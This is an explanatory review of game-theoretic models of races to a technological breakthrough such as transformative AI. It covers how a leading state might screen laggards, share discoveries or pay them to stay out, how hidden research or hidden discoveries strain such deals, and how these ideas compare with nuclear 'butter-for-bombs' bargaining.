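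States also keep secrets for reasons other than weakness. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken points out that the United States has long relied on classified capabilities for an advantage in war. A rival that took American silence for weakness would be badly mistaken. Mahnken worries that rivals who discount such capabilities may become confident enough to use force.

Unravelling also depends on every state wanting to look strong. A state bargaining over staying out might want to look strong to get better terms, or weak to avoid suspicion of racing in secret. An observer who does not know which motive the state has cannot tell what its silence means. *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* found that firms also withhold information, becoming 13 per cent less likely to report their own trial results after regulators approved a competitor's drug.

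The right rules could make a state's silence more informative about its progress. In Kim and Poggi's model, a firm applies publicly for a patent, and a rival that has made the same discovery can challenge the application at no cost by presenting proof. If the challenge succeeds, both may use the technology. A rival that does not challenge the patent therefore reveals that it has not made the discovery. Something similar might work between states if the leader announced a milestone and promised a benefit to any state that could prove it had reached the same point. A state that did not come forward would probably be behind, unless it valued its secrecy more than the benefit. However, states have no equivalent of a patent office to make the leader keep its promise.

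Pressing every state to disclose could do harm even if it doesn't reveal a close race. In *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2025) model firms that compete to be first to invest in a risky project. They find that policies promoting disclosure by all firms alike may backfire, especially when competition is severe.

Rewards for disclosure can also backfire. In Ding's example, raising a laboratory's private return on reporting from 4 to 7 produces more warnings, but the rival then speeds up after every one. Warnings slightly reduce the risk of an accident at the lower return but increase it at the higher one.

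### Offering a deal and seeing who accepts

A state that hides its progress may still reveal its prospects through the deals it accepts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the same three states compete for a prize worth 100 and that racing costs 10. Racing is then worth 30, 5 and −5 to them. A state that stays out normally gets nothing, but the leader offers technology worth 8 to any state that promises not to race. Assume for now that states keep their promises.

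| State's chance of winning | Value of racing, as the state sees it | Without an offer | With an offer worth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30 | Races | Refuses and races |
| 15% | 5 | Races | Accepts |
| 5%, and knows it | −5 | Stays out | Accepts |
| 5%, but believes it is 20% | 10 | Races | Refuses and races |

If states know their own chances, any state with less than an 18 per cent chance accepts. A leader that thought the three kinds of state equally likely would initially estimate its rival's average chance at 20 per cent. It would lower this to 10 per cent if the rival accepted and raise it to 40 per cent if the rival refused.

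Both weaker states would accept an offer worth 8, so it does not show which state is weakest. The leader would give away 16 in total to remove one competitor, because the weakest state would have stayed out anyway. An offer worth less than 5 would identify the weakest state, since only that state would take it, but it would not remove a competitor. The leader could start low and raise the offer after each refusal, but the weakest state would soon learn to wait for a higher offer.

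The last row shows why screening may also need disclosure. A state that knows little about the leader might reasonably think itself average, and at 20 per cent, racing looks worth 10. It therefore refuses the offer and enters a race it should have avoided. If the leader showed it the truth, it would stay out even without payment. Otherwise the leader would have to offer more than 10.

But revealing the states' true chances can also raise the total cost of keeping every rival out. Suppose that all three states believed they had a 20 per cent chance. An offer worth slightly more than 10 to each would keep them all out, at a total cost of just over 30. If they knew their true chances, the weakest would leave without payment and the next would accept a little over 5, but the strongest would want more than 30, bringing the total to more than 35. Disclosure would still save money if the leader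 only wanted to remove the weaker states.

Kim and Poggi find another way disclosure can weaken the leader's bargaining position. A firm that learns of its rival's breakthrough can adjust its own research, which improves its prospects if there is no deal. They conclude that firms conceal their breakthroughs when winning is very valuable and challenges to patents often succeed.

### Bluffs, secret programmes and refusals

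A capable state might accept the technology and go on racing in secret. Suppose that a state that cheats has an even chance of losing the technology and faces no other penalty. In the example, the strongest state then expects 30 + 4 = 34 from accepting and cheating, and 30 from refusing. The state with a 15 per cent chance expects 9 from cheating and 8 from keeping its promise. Only the weakest state, which would lose by racing, keeps its promise. All three accept, so the leader can no longer tell from acceptance which states cannot compete.

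Such mimicry is less attractive if the leader offers something that weak states need but a capable state already has or can make for itself. If the technology were worth 8 to the weaker states but only 1 to the strongest, the strongest would gain 0.5 on average by pretending. A small inconvenience, such as admitting inspectors, would outweigh that. Technology that is useful in the race makes mimicry more attractive, since a state that plans to cheat may value it most.

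Weak states may also bluff. Giving every state the same amount would remove the reward for looking more dangerous than others, but a state that never meant to race could still spend 2 on a token programme and receive 8 for stopping it. A generous standing offer might therefore create the programmes it was meant to prevent. The leader could demand proof of real progress before giving anything, which the weakest state could not supply. But the state with a 15 per cent chance would then have to show its work to a rival before receiving anything.

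A refusal is also hard to interpret, because it may come from a strong state or from a weak one that overrates itself. Showing weak states how far behind they are before making the offer would prevent some mistaken refusals. However, the leader could then tell more clearly from the remaining refusals which states are close rivals, and that knowledge brings the dangers of a close race.

### Watching what a recipient can do

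Declarations and inspections show what a state has more easily than what it lacks. In Kocourek's model, a firm can prove that it has made a breakthrough but not that it has not. Similarly, inspectors who visit a declared laboratory can confirm that the state is at least that capable. They would also have to rule out a better laboratory elsewhere before they could call the state an incapable laggard. They could realistically do so only if serious work requires something hard to hide, such as a rare material or a very large plant.

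Voluntary declarations can be misleading even when all of them are true. In Ding's example, about 18 per cent of advanced laboratories with evidence of a danger report it, compared with 28 per cent of less advanced ones with such evidence, because the advanced laboratories lose more if their rival speeds up. An observer who judged the field by its public warnings would therefore underestimate how advanced it was. Ding suggests comparing those warnings with confidential records that laboratories must give to an oversight body.

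Confidentiality can also make the news less provocative. When Ding lets laboratories report dangers privately to those who can guard against them, the chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning falls from 61 to 8 per cent. An international inspectorate might learn how capable each state was without sharing everything it learned with all of them. It would still have to tell a state that was behind enough to convince it to stay out, and tell the leader enough to justify the payment.

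After transferring some technology, the leader can watch how the recipient uses it. A state that quickly gets a complicated machine running, repairs it and improves it evidently has skilled people, while a state that keeps asking for help may not. But a capable state can pretend to struggle. The transfer also teaches the recipient something, so the leader's advantage may already be smaller by the time it discovers that the recipient learns fast.

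The leader could limit this loss by sharing older technology first and seeing the results before sharing more. It would give away even less if it offered access only through an online interface. The leader could then see which tasks the recipient used the technology for, but would learn little about the recipient's own skill.

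## When would a state accept technology in return for staying out?

Even when a leader knows how far behind a laggard is, it must decide whether keeping the laggard out of the race is worth sharing any technology. The laggard must decide whether that technology is worth more than its own chance of winning. Stafford and Trager model these decisions, assuming both states can see the gap from the start. They wrote the model with AI in mind but argue that its structure also fits other races to be first to a milestone.

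### How the race works

Each state holds a stock of discoveries, and each discovery builds on the one before. The gap is how many more discoveries the leader has. In every period, each state chooses whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research produces one discovery with probability ν, which is the same for both states, so the laggard can overtake the leader by chance.

The race ends when a discovery turns out to be the decisive breakthrough, which Stafford and Trager call transformative AI. Nobody knows how many discoveries it will take. Each time a state gets further than anyone has before, there is a probability θ that it has reached the breakthrough. A laggard that is repeating the leader's discoveries cannot reach it, so it has to catch up first. In every period after the breakthrough, the winner receives a prize, τ, and the loser suffers a loss, κ. The loss works much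 like enmity in the 2023 model.

In each period, a state that does research also has a probability φ of causing a failure, such as an accident with a new system, and every failure lowers each state's payoff by λ. When either state does research for one period, each state's expected loss from that research is therefore λφ. A discovery that the leader passes on carries no such risk, because the leader has already tested it.

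Ordinary discoveries are useful too. Each one is worth α per period to a state that has it alone, or half of α to each state if both have it. Suppose α is 0.9, the leader has 12 discoveries and the laggard has 10 of the same ones. The laggard earns 10 × 0.45 = 4.5 per period, and the leader earns 4.5 + 2 × 0.9 = 6.3 because it has two discoveries to itself. If the leader shares one of those two, it drops to 5.85 and the laggard rises to 4.95. The leader loses exactly what the laggard gains, so it will share a discovery only if it gets something else in return.

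At the end of each period, both states learn who made a discovery and who caused a failure. The state that is ahead then chooses how much of its technological lead to share, from none to all of it.

### One old discovery for each new one

In the agreement that Stafford and Trager analyse, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it hands over one older discovery that the laggard lacks. If the leader goes from 12 discoveries to 13, the laggard goes from 10 to 11, and the gap stays at two. If the new discovery is the breakthrough, the race ends and the leader shares nothing more.

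The leader breaks the agreement if it keeps a new discovery without sharing an old one, and the laggard breaks it if it does any research. Under a threat that game theorists call a grim trigger, a single breach ends cooperation for good. Both states then go back to whatever they would have done without a deal, which may be a race that lasts until the breakthrough.

The agreement depends on the shared discoveries coming from the same line of research as the breakthrough, so that they would help the laggard if it started racing again. A laggard that has stayed out of the race for 20 periods is no further behind than when it began, and the leader has as much reason to keep sharing as it did at the start. Paying the laggard money would not have this effect, because the gap would grow.

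The agreement also saves money and reduces risk, because only one state pays for research and only one can cause failures. The laggard's stock still grows about as fast as if it did its own research. Gallini and Winter (1985) made part of this argument in *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation*, which identified the elimination of inefficient research spending as one of the gains when rival firms license technology to each other.

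States may not reach a deal that both would keep. In Stafford and Trager's model, they could also race, each because it expects the other to. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, which contains no sharing, all-out racing and mutual restraint are both stable at intermediate levels of danger. In one of their examples, a leader facing a rival that never slows down earns 0.340 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down for a while, and 0.345 if it races at once. Constant racing is no longer stable when danger is high, and permanent restraint is not stable when danger is low.

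### A laggard with no hope of winning

In what Stafford and Trager call the Hopeless Laggard effect, a state that is far enough behind gives up, or at least accepts any reasonable offer. They prove that the effect holds only if ordinary discoveries are not too valuable. Otherwise, a state with no chance of reaching the breakthrough may keep doing research for the discoveries along the way, and its research can still cause failures.

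In their numerical examples, the discount factor is 0.95, so each state values a benefit in the next period at 95 per cent of the same benefit now. A benefit of 1 in every period from the next one onwards is then worth 0.95/0.05 = 19 today. The probability of a discovery is 0.4, and the expected cost of failures is 0.25. For a laggard too far behind to win, a period of research has an expected value of 0.4 × 19 × α/2, or 3.8α. It costs 1 for the research and 0.25 for the failures it may cause. Such a laggard therefore stops on its own if α is below about 0.33.

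If α is higher, the laggard will keep going unless the leader makes a deal. The leader has no reason to fear losing to the laggard, but it does fear the failures. Withholding one discovery gives the leader an extra α/2 per period until the breakthrough, but it also sets off the laggard's research, which lowers the leader's payoff by 0.25 per period over the same time. The leader will therefore share only if α/2 is at most 0.25, meaning α is at most 0.5.

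| Benefit of each discovery, α | Very distant laggard, if offered nothing | Leader | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Stops research | Shares nothing | No race |
| 0.33 to 0.5 | Continues research | Shares | No race |
| Above 0.5 | Continues research | Refuses to share | Race |

Sharing technology keeps a hopeless laggard out of the race only in the middle row. That row disappears if the expected cost of failures falls below about 0.15, because a leader with so little to fear from accidents will not share at any value of α that would make the laggard race. The row covers a wider range of α when research is more dangerous. If the expected cost of failures were 0.45, the leader would share with a very distant laggard even at an α of 0.9.

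All of this relies on Stafford and Trager's assumption that a state's research is as likely to harm the leader as the leader's own, however far behind the state is. This may overestimate the risk from a weak state, since *Safety Not Guaranteed* found that a laggard with little capability does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. It may underestimate the risk from a state whose laboratories lack the leader's experience. The leader's willingness to deal with a hopeless laggard depends entirely on this risk, and neither paper measures it for a real technology.

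### A gap that is neither too small nor too large

When ordinary discoveries are too valuable for the Hopeless Laggard effect to occur, a deal may still be possible at a moderate gap. The laggard must be close enough to worry the leader, but not so close that it would rather try to win. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. Their example uses the same discount factor, discovery probability and failure cost as above, but the benefit of each discovery is 0.9, the chance that a discovery at the frontier is the breakthrough is 0.1, the prize for winning is 1 per period and the loss is 4 per period. At a gap of 1 the laggard refuses the deal, at a gap of 2 both states accept it, and at a gap of 3 or more the leader refuses.

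The table shows how much each state gains or loses by cooperating when the model is solved with these numbers. The amounts are multiples of the cost of one period of research. The leader's amounts apply when it has just made a discovery and must hand over an old one, because it is most tempted to break the deal then.

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning if both race | Laggard's gain from the deal | Leader's gain from the deal | Result |
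|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | 3.3 | Laggard refuses |
| 2 | 24% | 2.2 | 0.8 | Both accept |
| 3 | 17% | 5.8 | −0.5 | Leader refuses |
| 4 | 12% | 7.8 | −1.3 | Leader refuses |

The deal is worth the same to the laggard no matter how far behind it is, because the laggard always receives one discovery for each one the leader makes. But the value of racing drops quickly as the gap grows.

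As the gap widens, a deal becomes more attractive to the laggard but less attractive to the leader. Handing over a discovery lowers the leader's payoff by 0.45 per period for ever, or 9 in total. Avoiding a race is worth about 12.3 to the leader at a gap of 1, because it might well lose. At a gap of 2 that falls to 9.8, which is still more than the leader gives up by sharing. At a gap of 3 it is only 8.5, so the leader would rather keep its discovery and let the laggard race.

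In this example, the laggard that gets a deal has a 24 per cent chance of winning, so it is hardly incapable. A laggard with a 12 per cent chance gets no deal, and it races anyway because research is worthwhile in itself at this value of α. A laggard with no chance of winning also races for this reason.

The example uses only one set of numbers, and the general result is less secure than the Hopeless Laggard effect. Stafford and Trager derive it partly from numerical computation. It holds if discoveries come quickly, each has only a small chance of being the breakthrough, the benefit of ordinary discoveries is in a middle range, and the stakes of winning are high, though these conditions may not be necessary. If ordinary discoveries are too valuable, no gap between the leader and the laggard makes a deal possible, because the leader will not share its discoveries and the laggard wants to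 make its own.

Acceptance also depends on the terms of the exchange. At a gap of 3, the laggard would gain 5.8 and the leader would lose only 0.5, so both might accept a deal in which the leader shares less, say one old discovery for every two new ones. But the gap would then grow, and the leader would be more tempted to stop sharing. The main model considers only the one-for-one exchange, so the refusals in the table apply only to that deal.

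### Why higher stakes can help

Higher enmity always makes a race more dangerous in the 2023 model, but Stafford and Trager find that it can also make a deal possible. They reduce the loss from coming second in their example from 4 to 1 and leave everything else unchanged. The laggard now accepts at any gap, since coming second is no longer so bad. For the same reason, the leader refuses at any gap. Even when it is only one discovery ahead, avoiding a race is worth about 7.8 to it, less than the 9 it would lose by sharing.

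When the stakes are higher, the leader is willing to deal with weaker laggards, but close laggards are more likely to refuse, so deals work at wider gaps. With a loss of 8 in the same equations, a deal works at a gap of 3. With a loss of 16, it works at gaps of 4 and 5, where the laggard's chance of winning is about 12 and 8 per cent. With a loss of only 2, a deal can still work, at a gap of 1. Stafford and Trager warn that deals between such close rivals may be an artefact of counting discoveries in whole numbers. With finer steps, there might always be some very small gap at which the laggard refuses.

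This gives the proposal some support in the races that worry people most. A leader that greatly fears losing may be willing to share technology with a state that has only a small chance of winning. That chance still has to be large enough to matter. In all of these examples, α/2 is greater than the expected cost of failures, so once the gap is large enough, the leader no longer cares whether the laggard stays out, whatever the stakes. Higher stakes can also break an existing deal. At a gap of 2, the laggard accepts when the loss is 4 but refuses when it is 8. A state that had agreed to stay out might therefore want to re-enter if it came to see the technology as more decisive.

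### Other models of who gets a deal

The pattern also holds in Spaniel's (2019) *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, which models bargaining between a state that might build nuclear weapons and a rival that would lose power if it did. A state that finds the weapons too expensive stays out without an offer, as does one that fears a preventive war. The rival makes concessions only in the middle range between these two cases, and the other state accepts them at once. The deal lasts because the state would start building if the concessions stopped, much as a laggard in Stafford and Trager's model would start racing. Game Theory 101's *Bargaining over Proliferation*, a short summary of the same work, concludes that the puzzle is why bargaining ever fails.

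Spaniel's middle range, though, is about the costs and benefits of building, not the distance between two competitors. Volpe (2018), in *Threatening Proliferation*, comes closer to the idea of a gap. He argues that a state's nuclear programme gives it the most leverage over the United States when it first becomes able to produce the material for a bomb. Before that, its threat to build one is weak. Afterwards, each step makes it harder for the state to convince anyone that it will stop. Volpe, too, calls this the "Goldilocks zone", but he explains its upper end differently. In Stafford and Trager's model, a close laggard refuses a deal because it would rather try to win, whereas in Volpe's account an advanced state may want a deal and fail to get one because nobody trusts its promise.

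Bas and Coe reach almost the opposite conclusion in *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), finding that nuclear deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or when others believe it is nearly finished. A late deal must be more generous, but the threat of immediate conflict enforces it, whereas only sanctions enforce an early one. A state that expects a generous late offer will refuse an early one and continue its programme.

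Bas and Coe follow one state's progress towards a weapon, with military action as the final threat, while Stafford and Trager compare two states racing for something that neither has yet and leave out war. Like Stafford and Trager, Bas and Coe find that a state that poses no threat gets nothing, because a deal is possible only if there would otherwise be a costly conflict. But Bas and Coe's result also exposes a weakness in the one-for-one exchange. Stafford and Trager's laggard cannot improve its terms by getting closer, whereas a real state might notice that stronger laggards get better offers and race for a while to become one.

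A large gap can also make the leader unwilling to share technology for a reason unrelated to racing. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models an advanced country that can offer a less advanced one a dual-use technology, meaning one with both civilian and military uses. Each country then divides its resources between weapons and consumer goods. Better technology makes the laggard richer, which would benefit the leader if it could seize some of that wealth in a war, but it also leads both countries to arm more. When the gap is large and peace is insecure, the second effect can outweigh the first, and the leader blocks the transfer. The paper also examines patents that crossed borders between 1995 and 2018. Transfers from leaders to laggards were less frequent than other transfers when the technological gap was larger and when there was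 conflict, as measured by sanctions.

The laggard in that study promises nothing in return, and patents are only a rough measure of the technology a rival would want. Still, the study points to a drawback of sharing that Stafford and Trager leave out. In their model, sharing only divides the benefit of a discovery. If the laggard could also turn the discovery into weapons, the leader would need a stronger reason to share, and sharing would work over a narrower range of gaps, with the largest gaps ruled out first.

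Laggards may be harder to keep out when the leader is cautious. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing and racing, with no transfers between them. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level and do not fear a catastrophe enough, both race. When they fear it enough, both pause without compensation. Under other conditions, the leader pauses and the laggard races, because the leader's pause gives the laggard a small chance of overtaking. A deal would then have to compensate the laggard for giving up that chance.

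### What an incapable laggard can bargain with

In the article that contains the proposal, Emery-Xu and colleagues note that states may learn they are far behind and "cede the prize to their opponent". In Stafford and Trager's model, a state that is far behind stops its research without a deal only where ordinary discoveries are worth little. Otherwise it continues, and can still cause accidents. More information about the gap will not make it stop, because it already knows it will lose.

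Stafford and Trager state in their abstract that when the rewards of winning are high, the gap must be "neither too large nor too small". This is awkward for a proposal aimed at the weakest states. A weak state can bargain with its chance of winning and with the failures it might cause. An incapable laggard has almost no chance of winning, so it must rely on the risk of failures. The proposal therefore makes most sense when the technology is dangerous to develop as well as to possess, and the laggard would keep developing it with no hope of winning. If the technology endangers others only once somebody has completed it, the leader would do better to share its discoveries with a stronger rival.

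The model also defines being behind narrowly. Both states make discoveries at the same rate, so the laggard has started late but is not slow. A state with few scientists or little money would be slow as well. It would pose less of a threat and gain less from its own research, which makes it more likely to stay out without a deal. It would also gain more from a deal, because the leader's discoveries would reach it faster than it could make its own, but the leader would have even less reason to offer one. Stafford and Trager do not examine this case, although it may best describe most states that cannot compete.

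This model treats the gap as known, so it offers no way to identify laggards. Suppose the leader in the earlier example did not know the gap and made the same offer to every laggard. A laggard at a gap of 1 would refuse. Laggards at gaps of 2, 3 and 4 would all accept, the weakest most eagerly, so the leader would learn from an acceptance only that its rival was not very close. The leader gains from a deal only with the laggard at a gap of 2, so the other two have a reason to pretend they are closer than they are.

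## Why share technology instead of paying, and what if cheating is hidden?

Money looks like a simpler inducement than technology, because a payment gives the laggard no knowledge it could use in the race, and the two states can agree on an amount without deciding what counts as one discovery. But the laggard can take a single payment and keep racing, so Stafford and Trager conclude that lump sums work only where some authority can enforce the contract. They therefore extend their model to payments over time, which the leader continues for as long as the laggard does no research.

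### How payments unravel

Paying is difficult because the gap between the leader and the laggard grows while the leader pays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader makes one discovery a year and that a laggard would give up without payment if it were five discoveries behind. The laggard starts two behind, and the leader promises to pay it at the end of each year it stays out of the race.

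If the laggard stays out in the year when the gap is four, the gap will have reached five by the time the payment is due. The leader can then keep its money, because the laggard will not race from that far behind. The laggard foresees this, so it races while the gap is still four.

A year earlier, the gap is three. By the time the payment is due, the gap is four and the laggard is about to race whatever the leader does. The leader gains nothing by paying, so it does not pay, and the laggard, foreseeing this, races at three. The same reasoning applies at two, so the deal fails before the first payment. Paying at the start of each year would not help, because at a gap of four the laggard would have no later payments to lose and would take the money and race anyway.

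The one-for-one exchange of discoveries avoids this problem because the gap stays at two. Letting the laggard use the leader's technology through an online interface would probably work more like a payment, because the laggard would learn little and fall further behind.

The unravelling depends on the laggard knowing roughly when the payments will end. If the leader makes discoveries only occasionally, the gap may stay at four for years, and the leader must keep paying. Suppose the leader pays 1 at the end of each year the gap stays at four, racing from that gap is worth 3 to the laggard, and next year's money is worth 95 per cent of this year's. If the leader has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery each year, the laggard can expect payments worth about 1.4 before they stop, so it races. If the chance is 5 per cent, it can expect about 9.7, so it stays out and takes the money. Stafford and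 Trager find that sharing works and payments fail when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the decisive breakthrough is probably far off.

In some of the cases studied, wealth transfers only postpone the race. The leader pays the laggard not to race for a while, then stops once the leader is so far ahead that it would rather accept a race than keep paying.

Governments have reason to worry that a promise of this kind will be broken. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, argues that the United States has repeatedly punished adversaries that took steps to limit their nuclear programmes, naming Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya. The promises in those cases concerned sanctions relief, not cash, but a laggard that knew this record might doubt any leader that was coming to need its restraint less.

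### Where money works better

Stafford and Trager also find cases in which only payments work. Their main example suggests why. If each ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period, the leader refuses to share with a laggard too far behind to win, and the laggard does research for the discoveries along the way.

The laggard gains about 2.2 from each period of that research, after its own costs, and the leader loses about 3.7. Only 0.25 of the leader's loss comes from the risk of failures. The rest comes from no longer being the only one with the discoveries that the laggard repeats. Sharing cannot prevent that loss, because the laggard ends up with the discoveries either way. A payment of 3 per period can prevent it, because the laggard gets more than it would from research, and the leader gives up less than it would lose. The payments also do not unravel, because a laggard that values ordinary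 discoveries this highly will threaten to do research however far behind it is.

This matters for the weakest states because the one-for-one exchange offers them a deal only when their accidents worry the leader enough, whereas the leader can also use money to keep its monopoly on what it has already discovered. The calculation assumes that the laggard cares only about the total value it receives. But a government might refuse payment for falling further behind every year, particularly if it feared how the leader would use its advantage.

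Payments also withstand surprises better than technology sharing does. Stafford and Trager note that the danger of renewed racing declines as the gap between leader and laggard widens. A laggard that has received technology for ten years is still two discoveries behind, and a sudden rise in the stakes might tempt it back into the race. One that has received money for ten years may be too far behind for the temptation to matter. Although the laggard's fading threat to race can wreck a wealth transfer beforehand, it also makes any transfer that survives safer.

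### If the laggard does research in secret

The analysis so far assumes that each state sees what the other does. In an extension that Stafford and Trager call Hidden Research, the leader cannot tell whether the laggard is working on the technology it promised to give up. The laggard keeps receiving discoveries, so even if its secret programme goes badly, it never falls further behind than it was at the start.

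A laggard that cheats in secret cannot use anything it discovers beyond what the leader has shared, since the leader would notice. It also still pays for the research, and its tests can still fail. If one does, the leader learns that the laggard has been cheating, and the agreement ends.

Whether the laggard cheats depends heavily on when the breakthrough is likely to come. In the main example, a secret programme lowers the laggard's payoff by 1.25 per period, including the expected harm from its own failures, and winning the race instead of losing it raises the payoff by 5 per period for ever. Suppose that secret research gives the laggard a 40 per cent chance of winning. If each of the leader's discoveries has a 10 per cent chance of being the breakthrough, the programme's total loss is about 14 in present value and the chance of winning is worth about 17, so the laggard cheats. If each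 discovery has only a 1 per cent chance, the loss rises to 23 because the programme will probably have to run for much longer, and the chance of winning is worth less than 3 because any victory is likely to come much later. These sums leave out the risk of being discovered and the effect of a second researcher in bringing the breakthrough forward, but Stafford and Trager's computations point in the same direction. The agreement holds when the breakthrough is many periods away, or when failures are very likely or very harmful. In other cases the laggard would gain by cheating, and the leader, expecting that, never agrees to share.

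Stafford and Trager assume that secret tests are as likely to cause a failure as open ones, although a hidden programme would presumably test on a smaller scale. They argue that this assumption is not essential, because even with no chance of getting caught, some laggards would rather take the leader's discoveries for free than pay for their own research. They also suggest that a little undetected cheating might help by attracting laggards that would otherwise refuse the agreement, without alarming the leader much. Large-scale cheating would require hiring and equipment that others would probably notice.

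In the extension, a failure by the laggard is proof of research, so the leader never accuses an honest partner. Real suspicions are less certain. Bas and Coe built a separate model of nuclear bargaining in which one state sees another's progress only imperfectly. Without a deal, the watching state waits until the weapon seems imminent and then attacks. The other state sometimes surprises it by finishing early, and it may also fight a preventive war by mistake. A leader that could misread the evidence might end an agreement that its partner was honoring.

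### If the leader hides its discoveries

The leader can cheat too, by hiding its new discoveries so that it owes nothing for them. When the laggard cannot see whether the leader has discovered anything, a rule that the leader shares one old discovery for each new one is useless. In their Hidden Discoveries extension, Stafford and Trager instead have the leader share one discovery at a fixed interval, and the bargain ends if the leader ever misses a date.

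Luck can break this agreement even when both states are honest. Suppose the leader is two discoveries ahead, has a 40 per cent chance of a new one in each period, and shares one every three periods. If it finds nothing, it shares its two extra discoveries in the third and sixth periods and has none left to share in the ninth. The chance of finding nothing in the first nine periods is only 1 per cent, but the risk returns whenever the gap becomes small. The laggard cannot tell whether the leader has run out or is holding back, so it starts racing in either case. Sharing less often makes this less likely, but the gap then tends to grow, which weakens the laggard's threat, just as payments do.

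The computations suggest that the timetable works if the pace and value of ordinary discoveries are both in a middle range and each discovery is unlikely to be the breakthrough. Stafford and Trager add that hidden discoveries may matter less than they seem to, because a leader usually has to use a discovery to profit from it, which reveals it. The leader could still move closer to the breakthrough in secret, but a laggard that keeps its promise has already conceded the breakthrough.

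Each extension is a demanding test because one state can see nothing the other does, but neither lets both states hide things at once. Both extensions concern hidden actions, since the states know the size of the initial gap and that they are equally good at research, and the uncertainty is about what they do after making the deal. Emery-Xu and colleagues study hidden capability, which is a separate problem. Inspectors who could see every laboratory might confirm that a state was doing no research and still not know how well it would do if it started.

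### Concessions that last

In the "butter-for-bombs" deals that Spaniel models, concessions to a potential nuclear state can continue indefinitely without any transfer of technology. This seems to contradict the argument that payments unravel.

Suppose two states dispute benefits worth 100 a year. The weaker state can claim 30 without nuclear weapons and 50 with them, but building them would cost it the equivalent of 8 a year, so building is worth 42 to it. If the stronger state offers slightly more than 42, the weaker state does not build, and the stronger state keeps almost 58 instead of 50. The stronger state has no reason to cut the offer the next year, because the weaker state would then build.

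The last step holds only if the rival can still build next year. This assumption explains why payments work in Spaniel's butter-for-bombs model but fail in a race. In the model, a state that waits keeps its ability to build, and a weapon is still worth building after others have one because a second nuclear state also gains bargaining power. In a technology race, the leader moves further ahead each year, and whoever comes second loses.

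Spaniel (2016), in *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, argues that nuclear bargaining fails for two main reasons, one of which is that a state expects to lose its ability to build nuclear weapons. The state expects its rival to stop making concessions once that happens, so it builds while it can. A temporary opportunity to build can have the same effect. Spaniel's 2019 book, also titled *Bargaining over the Bomb*, gives the origins of the Cold War as an example. After the Second World War the United States was too exhausted to threaten a preventive war credibly, so the Soviet Union had reason to build its bomb before that changed. Spaniel agrees with Stafford and Trager that a fading ability to compete is a problem, and their exchange of discoveries is a way to keep the laggard able to compete.

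Spaniel's other reason is uncertainty, including about whether a state is able to build. Suppose the stronger state thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that building would cost its rival 18 a year instead of 8. A rival with the higher cost would accept 32. Offering 42 is safe and leaves the stronger state with 58. Offering 32 leaves it with 68 if its rival accepts and 50 if its rival builds, an average of 64.4. It therefore makes the lower offer and accepts a 20 per cent risk of a new nuclear state. The danger comes from hidden capability, not cheating, and the stronger state would avoid it if it learned its rival's true cost.

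A state that could build nuclear weapons very cheaply might also get nothing. *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a political scientist's post on the blog Duck of Minerva about an early version of the theory, explains that such a state would demand almost as much as if it already had the weapons. Its rival would save little by making a deal and might prefer to attack. A potential nuclear state can therefore gain by making weapons more expensive for itself to build, for instance by dismantling some of its equipment.

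### Does more capability bring more concessions?

Spaniel also reports evidence that a state's nuclear proficiency, its ability to produce nuclear weapons, makes other states comply with it. The test looks at whether the target of a military threat or action responds with one of its own, which is called dispute reciprocation. Proficiency is hard to measure. Smith and Spaniel (2020), in *Introducing ν-CLEAR*, object that earlier measures treat every visible sign of it as equally informative, so they estimate it statistically as a hidden quantity behind those signs.

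This evidence is indirect. A state that backs down in a dispute has not necessarily offered anything in return for restraint, and proficient states tend to have stronger industries and conventional forces, which could also make others cautious. Some scholars argue that the ability to build nuclear weapons brings little leverage, because it invites sanctions and preventive strikes.

The relationship may also weaken as a programme advances. *Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe 2015), a dissertation on North Korea, Japan and Iran, gives two reasons why a state gains less from bargaining once it can produce material for a bomb. A more advanced state has to dismantle more and accept closer inspection to be believed. Its programme has also become more valuable to people at home, so it loses more by stopping. Volpe contrasts North Korea's willingness to offer assurances in 1994 with its reluctance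 to disable its programme in 2007.

These problems could affect a long-running technology-sharing agreement. In Stafford and Trager's model, only the gap between the two states matters, so a laggard with 30 discoveries to the leader's 32 is in much the same position as one with 10 to the leader's 12. By Volpe's reasoning, though, the more advanced laggard would find it harder to give up its option and to convince the leader that it had done so. Sharing would therefore preserve the laggard's threat, as intended, but gradually make its promise not to race less believable.

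### What changes when courts enforce the deal

Firms have long licensed technology to their competitors, sometimes to discourage them from developing something better. *Horizontal Licensing* (Hasson, 2004), an undergraduate thesis, reports that nearly 60 per cent of semiconductor firms voluntarily licensed technology to competitors. It also summarises the main theories, starting with *Deterrence by market sharing* (Gallini, 1984), which showed that an established firm may license its technology to a new competitor that has not yet done its own research, to give that competitor less reason to do any.

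The licensee in Gallini's theory does not have to promise anything about research. Suppose a new product would earn a firm 100, and the research costs 30 and succeeds half the time. A firm with no product expects to gain 20 from trying. If it already earns 60 from a licensed product, success would add only 40, so the firm stops because the research would cost 30 for an expected return of 20.

Sharing other discoveries with a laggard would not work in the same way, because a state that owns a civilian reactor, for example, still gains almost as much from being first to build a bomb. The shared discoveries may even make the laggard better at racing. Stafford and Trager's agreement therefore relies on a threat to end cooperation rather than, as Gallini's licence does, on the technology the licensee already has.

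Rockett (1990), also summarised by Hasson, considers a firm whose patent is about to expire and which expects two competitors. The firm licenses its technology early to the weaker one, which leaves the market too crowded for the stronger one to enter. In Hasson's own model, two existing firms use a licence to keep out a third. In one example, the third firm would earn 16 against a single merged firm and 9 against two firms that both have the better technology. If entry costs 12, it would enter after a merger but not after a licence.

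These results give a leader another reason to share with a weak state, unrelated to the danger that state poses. But Rockett's weaker firm joins the market, whereas the proposal is meant to keep the incapable laggard out of the race. A leader that strengthened a weak competitor to discourage a strong one would add a racer, and every racer may cause accidents.

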